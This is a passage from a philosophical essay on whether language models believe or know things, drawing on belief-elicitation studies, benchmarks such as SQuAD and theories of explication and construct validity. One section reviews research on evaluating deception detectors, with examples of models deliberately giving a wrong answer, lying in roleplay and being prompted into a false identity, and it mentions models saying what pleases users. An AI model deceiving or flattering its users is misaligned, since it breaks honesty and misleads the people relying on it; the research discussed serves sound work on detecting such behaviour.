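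For each case, they asked each model sixteen questions. One asked for a probability, and two asked how likely the event was on a five-step scale. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance, and the rest set a standard in one of three ways:

- screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%
- accept or refuse a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not
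- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

All three of these call for the same decision from someone who simply maximises the expected result. If r is the gain from the bet, or how many times worse it is to miss a case, the threshold is

t = 1 / (r + 1)

so r = 4 gives 20%. Smolin and Wilder used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

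They then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1 for each case. A single number with enough decimal places could encode any sixteen answers, so they had to restrict how z leads to answers. Their main restriction was monotonicity. A higher z may make the model much more likely to screen a patient or only slightly more likely, but it can never make the model less likely to screen him. For each decision they used

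log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z, with β > 0

where α and β can differ between questions but are the same for every patient. A question with a low α is one to which the model seldom answers "yes", and a high β means that its answer depends strongly on z. They anchored z to the model's stated probabilities, so that a z of 0.3 goes with an average report of 30%.

The test went as follows:

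1. They estimated α and β for each question from about four-fifths of the cases.
2. For each remaining case, they inferred z from only some of the answers, such as the three about likelihood.
3. They used z to predict the other answers, in this example the thirteen decisions.

Smolin and Wilder also made predictions in the other direction, from decisions to likelihoods. One of their measures, concordance, is the share of pairs of cases with different actual answers that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). The figures were much lower for weaker models and broadly rose with general capability. Smolin and Wilder left out cases in which they couldn't parse every answer. This removed 37% of the Werewolf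 cases for Llama 3.1 70B but hardly any for the strongest models, so the real gap between weaker and stronger models could be larger.

Predicting answers to a familiar kind of question is fairly easy, so they also tried unfamiliar kinds. They used two of the three framings, for instance thresholds and costs, to estimate how z leads to decisions, and then predicted decisions in the third. They did the same across domains, and then across framings and domains at once. Predictions for the strongest models still ranked the cases almost perfectly and had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.8, while those for weaker models got considerably worse. This is the most impressive result, because a statistical summary of a model's past answers about kidney disease need not predict its answers about Werewolf. Allowing two numbers per case, or a more flexible relation between the number and the answers, made almost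 no difference to the predictions.

The stated probability was a good guide by itself. For the best models, it achieved more than 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' decisions tracked the same z in all three framings, but the value of z at which they said "yes" depended on the framing and often differed from the instructed threshold. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder show the thresholds.

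Smolin and Wilder caution that their results may not carry over to long plans or open-ended conversation, because all their unknowns have two possible values and each question calls for a single decision. They also claim only that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting models, and acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every figure and still deny that models believe anything. If a programmer connected an ordinary risk calculator to the thirteen decision rules, a single number would predict its answers perfectly, but that would not show that the calculator believes anything. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator handles one domain in one format and that its formula explains its answers more simply than a belief would, so the evidence from unfamiliar framings and domains matters more than the high scores.

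### Facts for which one number fails

A similar test on A would use many facts and the four task variants from its table. One number per fact could represent how firmly A has it. A's scores of 98% and 30% on the lighthouse don't rule this out, because reversed questions may be harder for A for every fact, and a lower α allows for that.

Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, some with the name first and others with the description first. GPT-3 did much better on the description-first facts when asked for the name, and much better on the name-first facts when asked for the description. If z were higher for the description-first facts, GPT-3 should have done better on them with both questions, and if z were lower, it should have done worse on them with both. So there is no single degree to which GPT-3 had each of these facts, at least none that both questions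 measure.

An engineer could therefore find out whether A's mixed profile resembles GPT-3's. If she found no crossovers, asking whether A knows the fact would be more like asking whether a man is tall, where there is a single scale but no settled cut-off. If she found many, it would be more like asking whether one material is harder than another when different tests rank them differently. Either way, the experiment would not settle where to draw the line between knowing and not knowing.

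### Speaking and listening

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although the sentence may well be true. On the usual explanation, the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining by asserting it, and then denies that she believes it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used such sentences to test eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5, comparing each model's judgements as a speaker with its judgements as a listener.

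The models generally rated "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" worse than a normal sentence and better than a contradiction, as people do. Paraphrasing it made little difference. They accepted it much more readily when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding the second half as her own comment. When the models reasoned in writing, the worksheet setting raised acceptance by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence.

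Zheng and colleagues then described twelve situations that Robin might be in. In one task, a model rated how likely she was to say various things in each situation. In the other, it was told what she had said and rated how likely each situation was. The two sets of ratings should be consistent. If a model gives Robin no chance of saying a sentence in a certain situation, it should rule that situation out when told that she said it.

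The models' expectations about what Robin would say often conflicted with how they interpreted her words. In one situation, Robin has good evidence for something but still believes the opposite. For example, she has seen the safety report on a glass walkway but can't bring herself to trust it. Most of the models expected Robin to say that the thing wasn't so, and ruled out "It is so, but I don't believe it". Yet when told that she had said this, most of them treated the same situation as likely. Without written reasoning, models accepted situations that their own speaker ratings excluded between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the model family. With reasoning, they did so between 27% and 58% of the time. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models recalled a rule about Moore's paradox instead of thinking about Robin. The Qwen models and Haiku did mention Moore by name in over 89% of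 their written reasoning, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence about how they reached their answers.

The models didn't have to choose an unlikely explanation for the strange remark, because the twelve situations included reading aloud, which explains it well. One reason for caution is that nobody gave the two tasks to people, who may also be inconsistent here. The models were mostly small or medium-sized, and their ratings were about Robin's beliefs, not their own.

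Still, the result is awkward for a simple interpretation of these models. If we credit a model with the belief that people assert only what they believe, we can predict its ratings of what Robin would say quite well, but its ratings of why she said it rather badly. Smolin and Wilder's questions were each about a single patient, player or experiment, and it may be easier for a model to be consistent about a particular case than about a general rule that it has to use both to predict what someone would say and to explain why they said it.

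### Who has the belief

So far we have attributed the belief to the trained model, but it could also belong to an instance or a persona. A persona is a character, such as a helpful assistant, that many instances can present. This choice affects which answers count as contradictory.

Smolin and Wilder's patients included a 70-year-old man with no reported diabetes or high blood pressure. Suppose, with invented figures, that one instance of the model focuses on his age and estimates his risk of kidney disease at 30%. A second instance, told to screen him if the risk is at least 20%, focuses on his good health and decides not to. If we attribute both answers to one believer, the model believes the risk is 30% and does not act on that belief. But if the second instance would have estimated the risk at 12%, each instance has acted on its own belief, and they disagree only as two doctors might.

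Smolin and Wilder tested whether instances differ in this way. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers from one instance also helped to predict another's, but answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted each other better. This suggests that training gives instances much in common, and that each instance's beliefs may then change as it reasons. An interpretationist can attribute beliefs to both the model and its instances, and use whichever predict better.

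Goldstein and Levinstein suggest the same move in reply to the worry about instability. An instance that plays chess with you and one that writes you a poem may be two agents with different goals, each of which makes sense on its own. This reply is good when we can check it. In the patient example, we can ask the second instance for its own estimate, and if it also gives 30%, the contradiction returns.

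Attributing different beliefs to two instances is too easy an explanation when they differ only in the question they were asked. Suppose one instance of A names Winstanley when asked who designed the lighthouse, and another can't say what Winstanley designed. Before the questions arrived, the two had the same weights and the same empty context, so if one already believed that Winstanley designed the lighthouse, the other did too. If each instead forms its beliefs only on receiving the question, a belief predicts nothing beyond the answer we have just seen, and it explains that answer no better than a desire to fall explains why an apple drops. Asking one instance both questions doesn't avoid the problem, because its first answer puts the fact in its context, where models can easily reverse it.

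Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that unstable answers may be insincere. A model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. This could explain why a model agrees with whoever it is talking to, but it doesn't help explain A, since a user who asks what Winstanley designed would presumably be pleased to hear the right answer.

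### Why tests for deception need an answer

To test whether a detector can tell when a model is deceiving someone, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. To label an example, a researcher therefore has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues think that for current models this may be both hard to find out and underdetermined.

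In one example, Smith and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses. The user said that a correct answer would help him make a weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave the wrong letter, then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt his plan. A deceiver wouldn't normally announce this, so Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma was caught between refusing and following the instruction to give a letter. If it had stopped after the letter, an attempt to deceive the user would have explained its answer equally well. The two explanations differ in more than wording, unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature, because Gemma was trying to deceive the user on only one of them.

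Many tests also measure what a model believes in one conversation and treat that as what it believes in another. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding documents beneath the White House after a security breach. When the President asked whether everything was secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, and described its own upright posture and steady voice as if it were writing a novel. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was guarding anything. When they gave models MASK prompts and told them to stop roleplaying and describe themselves, the models nearly always dropped the character.

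Smolin and Wilder think their results support tests like MASK because they show that capable models have beliefs we can elicit. The results do give some support, but the models had no apparent reason to hide anything. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning a model usually works if its answers stay the same across rewordings, but that a model keeping up a lie may give consistent false answers. The researcher then has to rely on what the model said elsewhere, which means assuming that the belief carries over from one instance to another.

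Smith and colleagues also told Gemini, in its opening instructions, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, so they think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. Whether a lie detector should flag "I am Qwen" depends on whose belief counts. The trained model says in other conversations that it is Gemini, so if its belief counts, the statement is a known falsehood and the detector should flag it. If the belief of the instance in this conversation counts, the statement is an honest mistake and should not be flagged.

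## Whether a benchmark or a new definition can settle it

People who build lie detectors for models could avoid these disputes by defining a model's belief, for example as the answer it gives most often to a plain question in a fresh conversation. A benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, can define reading, knowing and understanding in the same way. If we define reading as passing a certain test, "it reads" will be true or false of every model that takes the test. Researchers came close to adopting such a definition of reading in the late 2010s.

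### SQuAD

In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) described reading comprehension as the ability to read text and then answer questions about it. They paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

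Researchers scored the answers in two ways. Exact match gives a point only for an answer identical to one that people gave. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's words that are in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the system gave. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the correct answer is "gravity" and a system answers "under gravity", its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67, while its exact match is 0.

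The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues built had an F1 of 51.0%, against 86.8% for people. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored 82.44% and 82.65% on exact match. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives the human scores as 82.30% on exact match and 91.22% on F1. Both systems were slightly ahead of people on exact match but nearly three points behind on F1. News reports said that computers could now read better than people.

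The human score was an unreliable standard. Someone who highlights "under gravity" has understood the paragraph as well as someone who highlights only "gravity", but may score lower. A system trained on tens of thousands of these answers can learn which words the crowdworkers tended to highlight, but a person new to the task hasn't had that chance. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival benchmark, reports that SQuAD's creators put human F1 at 90.5%, but that a different method gave 80.7%. By the lower figure, the best system had already outscored people in 2017, with 84.7%.

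### Sentences that fooled the systems

Months before the headlines, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had tested sixteen systems by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. One paragraph states that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. A system correctly answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. After Jia and Liang added a sentence saying that Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, it answered "Jeff Dean".

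They produced such sentences in four steps. Suppose the question is which ABC division handles domestic television distribution.

1. Software replaces some words with opposites or close relatives, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a false answer from a fixed list, such as "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution.
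4. People correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

These are the average F1 scores:

| | Original paragraph | One added sentence, picked at random | The most damaging of up to five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems | 75.4% | 46.6% | 36.4% |
| People | 92.6% | 89.2% | 79.5% |

People also do worse when only the worst of several attempts counts, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that column, the systems lost about 29 points and people lost about 3. Jia and Liang also tried adding ten words of gibberish that software had selected to mislead a particular system, and the average for four systems fell to 6.7%.

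A system that switches its answer to "Jeff Dean" has probably been matching words in the question with words in the paragraph. This works well on ordinary SQuAD questions because the sentence that shares the most words with the question usually contains the answer. None of these systems was a modern large language model, so the results don't show that current models would make the same mistake.

Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton tested in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018) whether systems needed both the passage and the question. On several benchmarks, systems did surprisingly well with only one of them. On bAbI, which consists of twenty kinds of question about short artificial stories, systems that saw only the story got more than half the answers right on fourteen of the twenty kinds. On another benchmark, built from children's books, systems needed only the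 last of the twenty sentences in each passage. But systems did badly on SQuAD when either part was missing. So doing well on SQuAD did require using the passage, even if it didn't require much understanding of it.

Another weakness of SQuAD was that every paragraph contained the answer, so a system never had to detect that an answer was missing. A second version in 2018 added 53,775 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, according to *Question Answering Survey* (2021). A strong system that scored an F1 of 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one.

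Researchers treated the added sentences and the unanswerable questions as evidence that the systems read badly. Neither would have had any bearing on whether the systems could read if "reads" had meant only "beats people on SQuAD", so the researchers must have been judging the benchmark by an idea of reading that they already had.

### General intelligence in ten parts

Researchers still propose definitions of this kind. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this with ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human cognitive abilities. The ten include general knowledge as well as reading and writing, and each counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.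 GPT-5 got all ten points for reading and writing and nine for general knowledge, but none for storing new long-term memories.

It would be hard to argue that each of the ten abilities contributes exactly a tenth of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores as well. That is good advice, and it also applies within each ability, because each of the ten scores is itself a total. Ten out of ten for reading and writing can hide a gap like the one Sun and colleagues found in GPT-5.2, a later version, which answered questions about Wikipedia pages much less accurately from screenshots than from typed text.

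The classification comes from research on people. Psychologists treat two vocabulary tests as tests of one ability largely because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Scores on the same tests may not be correlated across language models, and a researcher would have to test many models to find out.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose that a second invented model, B, takes the tests on the designer of the first Eddystone Lighthouse.

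| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 98% | 70% |
| Paraphrases | 90% | 68% |
| Reversed question | 30% | 67% |
| Two-step inference | 55% | 68% |
| Average | 68.25% | 68.25% |

Someone who wants a definite answer might say that a model knows the fact if it scores

- at least 65% on average, in which case both models know it
- at least 95% on the direct question, in which case only A does
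- at least 60% on every variant, in which case only B does.

Definitions that researchers have used also give conflicting results. A and B would both pass the sentence-completion test if each ranks "Winstanley" first. Only B would meet Calderon and colleagues' definition of knowledge, which requires more than half of the answers to each direct and reversed question to be right.

Each of the three rules fits badly with something we ordinarily say about knowledge. The rule about averages lets strong results make up for weak ones, so a model with 100%, 100%, 60% and 0% would pass although it never draws the inference. Mrs T, who still said that McKinley had been assassinated when she no longer knew what an assassination was, could have passed the rule about direct questions. The rule about every variant credits B with knowledge although it gives a wrong answer to the plainest question three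 times in ten. If a user asks B that question in two separate conversations, the chance of getting one right answer and one wrong one is

2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 42%

For A, the chance is about 4%. We would be reluctant to say that a person who wavered as much as B knew who designed the lighthouse.

A particular use can give a reason to prefer one model. Suppose that a museum wants an assistant for visitors, who will ask either the direct question or the reversed one. If q is the share of reversed questions, the models' success rates are

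A: 98 − 68q
B: 70 − 3q

These are equal when q is about 0.43. The museum should choose A if q is lower and B if q is higher. It needs only the scores and the visitors' questions to make this choice, so it doesn't have to decide which model knows who designed the lighthouse.

### Defining a concept by its test

The physicist Percy Bridgman would have welcomed a definition that mentions only tests. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view called operationalism. We measure the length of a field with a rod and the distance to a star with light. For Bridgman, these operations give us different concepts of length, which should strictly have different names.

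An operationalist would replace "knows who designed the lighthouse" with four concepts, one for each row of the table. The concept for direct questions would then clearly apply to A and, with a pass mark of 60%, the one for reversed questions clearly would not. But we would no longer have a word for what connects the four tests, and that connection was the reason for giving A all of them.

Operationalism also makes it hard to call a test bad. If "reading" meant only a SQuAD score, Jia and Liang could only have invented a second concept, not shown a fault in the test. Bridgman could rightly reply that scientists are free to abandon a concept that proves useless, but we can't call the SQuAD concept useless without some prior idea of what we wanted it for.

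In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin argue that a benchmark also can't define an ability because most of the things a model can do have no benchmark. A model may be able to organise a particular user's calendar even though nobody has written a test for that, and nobody is likely to produce a widely accepted test for writing beautiful poetry. They also point out that what we mean by an ability depends on where we plan to use the model, whereas a benchmark's questions are fixed in advance.

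### Explication

Rudolf Carnap suggested a more modest use for new definitions, as explications, or more exact replacements for everyday concepts. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) he gave the example of "fish". People once applied the word to whales as well, and zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes them. Carnap listed four requirements for an explication:

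- similarity to the everyday concept, though a considerable difference is acceptable
- exactness
- fruitfulness, meaning that the new concept figures in many general statements
- simplicity, which matters less than the other three

The three rules for A and B are equally exact and about equally simple, and each departs somewhat from ordinary usage, so the choice between them depends on fruitfulness. A researcher could test many models on thousands of facts, apply each rule, and see which rule best predicts other behavior, such as whether a model will use a fact correctly in an essay or keep asserting it when a user contradicts it. If the rule about every variant did best, she would have a good reason to adopt it.

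However, a different rule might best predict quiz answers. Zoologists were lucky that whales differ from fish in many ways at once, including how they breathe, feed their young and regulate their temperature, so one boundary serves many purposes. It is an open question whether any boundary for knowledge in language models would also serve many purposes.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart. The objection is fair when someone wants to know whether A knows, in the ordinary sense, who designed the lighthouse. A rule can give him a verdict, but it doesn't show that the verdict was already correct. Carnap could accept this, since he thought an explication is more or less satisfactory and it makes little sense to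 call it right or wrong.

Adopting a new definition is often sensible, even though it changes the subject. In England, the drink-driving limit is 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. A driver just under the limit may be drunk in the ordinary sense. The limit is useful because police officers and courts can apply it consistently, and research on accidents supports setting it somewhere in that region. A law about AI might need a similar rule for when a model "knows" how to make a weapon. Legislators would have to defend the rule by what it prevents, and could do so without claiming to have discovered what "know" means.

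### Construct validity

Psychologists face a similar problem when they design a test of something they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described construct validity, which a test has if it measures the quality its users mean to measure. Harding and Sharadin describe several kinds of evidence for it. The test should look like a good match for the ability, give results similar to those of other tests of the same ability, and be distinct from tests of different abilities. It should also resemble the situations in which people will rely on the ability.

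They illustrate this with a man named Kevin, who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If we test him only on Yuan vases, his success is evidence for his claim only if Yuan and Ming vases are similar enough. SQuAD had a similar fault. Its users hoped to learn about documents in general, but in many documents a sentence that resembles the question doesn't contain the answer.

Benchmarks often have weak construct validity. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks. The creators of about half wanted to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but did not define it clearly. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. A clearer definition would often help, for example by showing that a test of reasoning mostly measures vocabulary.

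Suppose that fifty models took the four lighthouse tests, and those that did well on one usually did well on the others. This would be good evidence that the tests measure something in common, but it wouldn't necessarily help with A. A would still score 98% on one test and 30% on another, just as some tall people are light although height and weight are correlated. To decide whether the reversed question is a valid test of knowing this fact, we would still need to know whether someone who knows the fact must be able to answer it, which is what the definition was supposed to settle.

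### What a model can do when it tries

Harding and Sharadin also propose an account of ability, based on the idea that someone can do a thing if she would succeed when she tried. Because it may sound odd to say that a model tries, they put the condition in terms of explanation. A model M can do X if and only if there are background conditions in which, across many questions, this reliably holds:

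if being directed at X best explains M's output, then M succeeds at X

Background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the procedure for choosing tokens and whether the model reasons in writing.

They explain the condition with an example. A user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, then asks it for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added anything. A tester can establish this by making two changes:

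1. She replaces 23 with 24. A model that is adding should change its answer to 58, while a model that is following the instruction will still output 57.
2. She replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". A model that is adding should keep its answer.

An output counts as an attempt at the task, whether or not it is correct, if it changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. Harding and Sharadin apply the same idea to tests that a model passes by accident. GPT-4, for instance, had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so its good score was weak evidence that it could reason about causes.

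Their account improves our description of A. Suppose testers ask A the reversed question 100 times. It names the right lighthouse 30 times and a wrong one 20 times. The other 50 times it gives a stock reply that it can't discuss an individual's work, as it also does when the question names other engineers. The stock replies don't count as attempts, so A succeeds in 30 of 50 attempts, or 60%. This is a reasonable way to treat refusals, including any that kept GPT-4 from naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It works less well for a plain "I don't know". If A gave that reply whichever engineer the question named, the testers would discard it too, although from a person it would be good evidence that he didn't know.

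On this account, A can also have an ability that it shows only in favourable conditions. If A nearly always answers the reversed question after writing a page of reasoning, it is able to answer it. Harding and Sharadin likewise recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best. A and B might then no longer be equal. But a prompt that contains the answer doesn't count as a favourable condition, because a model that repeats the answer isn't trying to recall anything.

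The account doesn't determine which ability we are talking about. Harding and Sharadin ask the tester to decide what counts as doing X before checking whether the model can do it. They offer a good way to find out whether A can name the lighthouse that Winstanley designed. But if X is *knowing* that he designed it, someone still has to decide which of the four tests are tests of X. They also leave open how often A's attempts must succeed for its success to count as reliable.

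Harding and Sharadin imagine that developers train a model so thoroughly that it never tries to produce hate speech, however users prompt it. In a footnote, they write that they are unsure whether it is determinately true or false that the model would succeed if it tried, because their notion of trying is so thin. They suggest amending their condition for such cases, so that a model has the ability only if some action practically available to it would lead to the result.

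### Quasi-belief

We could instead coin new words and keep the old ones unchanged. An engineer may want to know whether an assistant that is about to book her a flight takes 3/4 to mean 3 April or 4 March. If she asks whether it "believes" the date is in April, a colleague may object that programs have no beliefs. David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" lets her ask her question without having that argument. He says a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new word and leaves open whether models have real beliefs.

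In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk at the Simons Foundation, he applied the idea to what we are talking to, and argued that it is a quasi-agent, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, the rates in A's table don't describe any single quasi-agent, since each test began a new conversation. But A's quasi-agents all start out alike, so we can still ask whether a new one quasi-believes that Winstanley designed the lighthouse.

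The answer depends on what "can interpret" means. It could mean that at least one adequate interpretation includes the belief. In that case, A quasi-believes that Winstanley designed the lighthouse if we count the simple interpretation as adequate, even though it is wrong about 32% of A's answers. But another adequate interpretation might leave the belief out, so we can't predict how A will answer the reversed question just from knowing that it has the quasi-belief. "Can interpret" could instead mean that the *best* interpretation includes the belief. Then it is unsettled whether A has the quasi-belief if two interpretations are equally good, or if nobody has settled how to weigh accuracy against simplicity. Using the term "quasi-belief" therefore avoids the dispute about whether models have minds, but doesn't solve the problem about A.

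Chalmers replies to a related worry, that models are too unstable for us to interpret at all. He thinks their behaviour has a consistent core large enough to support many quasi-beliefs, and that they lack quasi-beliefs where they are too inconsistent. This is plausible for the quasi-belief that Paris is the capital of France, but it doesn't settle whether A is consistent enough.

Another objection is that the term covers too much. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, followed simple rules to turn what users typed into questions. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that we could say ELIZA quasi-desires to know more about the person it is talking to, although the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. Chalmers could answer, as interpretationists can about a robot vacuum cleaner, that ELIZA's simple rules predict its behaviour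 better than a desire would. Congdon also thinks that we must eventually decide whether a model has quasi-beliefs or actual ones. The engineer with the flight to book doesn't have to decide this, but someone who wants to know whether a model has a mind does.

### New attitudes and belief*

Chalmers (2025) also suggests, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, that researchers may need to replace everyday terms such as "belief" and "desire" with more precise ones for AI, because the everyday terms have much of the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary language. Philosophers call belief and desire propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. Chalmers's generalised propositional attitudes include states that fall short of belief or don't resemble sentences. For example, a thermostat represents the temperature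 as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, and a mouse has something like a map of its surroundings.

A broader range of attitudes could help us describe A. We could say that A has a one-way record of who designed the lighthouse, which it can use when it starts from the lighthouse but rarely when it starts from the man. That would be more exact than "believes" or "doesn't believe". If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, the difference would have to lie in the attitude, because "Winstanley designed the first Eddystone Lighthouse" and "The designer of the first Eddystone Lighthouse was Winstanley" are true in the same circumstances and so express one proposition.

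The drawback is that nobody yet knows much about one-way records. When we hear that a person believes something, we can draw on a lifetime's experience of how people with beliefs behave. Researchers would have to find out what else goes with a one-way record, such as whether a model that has one can recognise the lighthouse in a list.

Schwitzgebel's notion of belief\*, which leaves out consciousness, is less ambitious. He has since added to his earlier list the condition that the pattern be fairly stable unless new evidence against p turns up. ChatGPT 4.5 failed this sort of test when he asked it whether waffles are better than eggs. Its answer varied between the two, and sometimes it gave one only when he pressed it. He concluded that it probably had no belief\* on the matter.

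Schwitzgebel's conditions use words such as "consistently", "frequently" and "rarely" without figures, and he regards this imprecision as an advantage. He recommends ascribing a belief\* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. Model A does better than model B on the condition about direct questions, and B does better on the one about drawing conclusions. Schwitzgebel doesn't rank the conditions, so his definition doesn't determine which model does better overall, and he wouldn't want it to.

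Schwitzgebel also predicts that people will stop pronouncing the asterisk. A nursing robot might leave pills in a drawer, and someone might move them while it is away. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer and tells a colleague the pills are in there. It finds the drawer empty and asks who moved them. Everyone will say the robot thought the pills were in the drawer. After enough cases like this, Schwitzgebel expects, "believe" will simply come to apply to such machines.

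This may well happen, but the robot is an easy case, since it says, does and infers what a believer would. If a new use of "believe" developed around machines like that, speakers would again have little reason to decide what to say about a machine that has some of these abilities but lacks others, so the word could change its meaning and still leave A unsettled.

### Engineered knowledge

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a certain set of abilities and contrast with the "worldly" knowledge of human agents. They can therefore say that a model knows something while denying that it knows it in quite the way we do.

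A has instrumental knowledge of who designed the lighthouse if the abilities include only answering direct questions, but not if they include reliably answering reversed ones. So anyone who applies the concept to a single fact must still choose a set of abilities, as with the three rules for A and B. One advantage over a pass mark is that the word "instrumental" leads us to ask what the knowledge is for, which reminds us that we have to choose.

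Yildirim and Paul's second concept, worldly knowledge, is harder to reduce to a list of tests. They connect it with world models, the structured representations that cognitive scientists use to explain how people reason about objects, places and causes. A person with such a model of the Eddystone Rocks could work out that a lighthouse there must withstand storms, even if she had never read that it must. Two systems could give the same answers to the questions in the table even if only one had such a model. The difference between them would then be in how they produced their answers.

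## Whether an explanation of how models work can settle it

Engineers can examine how a language model produces its answers, so they may be able to tell which of two systems has an internal model of the Eddystone Rocks. Perhaps they could also discover whether model A knows who designed the first lighthouse there. Scientists have sometimes discovered what a word applies to when its ordinary users couldn't tell, and the usual example is gold.

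### Gold and whales

People once identified gold by its colour, its weight and its resistance to acids. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam explained how their word could still have applied to exactly the metal that chemists now call gold:

1. Speakers apply "gold" to some familiar samples.
2. They mean it to cover anything with the same underlying nature as those samples, although they don't know what that nature is.
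3. Chemists discover that the samples consist of atoms with 79 protons.
4. It follows that a yellow metal with different atoms was never gold, even if it would have fooled Archimedes.

"Knows" might work in the same way. Its familiar samples include pupils who know their times tables and people who know where they live. Suppose psychologists discovered a single state behind all these samples, which explained why the abilities of someone who knows a fact occur together. Whether A knew who designed the lighthouse would then depend on whether it was in that state with regard to the lighthouse, not on its scores of 98% on the direct question and 30% on the reversed one. The premise that nothing else settles the matter would be false, and nobody would have to choose a pass mark. Fluent speakers could be unsure about A because they couldn't tell whether it was in that state, just as Archimedes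 could be unsure whether a yellow lump was gold.

Carnap's example of whales is a less clear case of such a discovery. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because the law required merchants to pay for the inspection of fish oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that whale oil was fish oil. The jurors could have accepted everything he said about lungs and milk and still thought that "fish", in the law and the market, meant any finned creature that lives in the sea. The biological facts don't require the modern boundary either. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so if we classified strictly by descent, either whales would be fish or lungfish wouldn't be. The facts about whales gave people a good reason to change how they used the word, but it is much less clear that everyone who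 had called a whale a fish was wrong.

### Jade

Chinese craftsmen carved nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite began to arrive from Burma in large amounts in the eighteenth century. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the two are different minerals, but people went on calling both jade. Putnam mentions jade as a word that covers two substances, and further chemistry could not have settled whether jewellers should keep using it for both.

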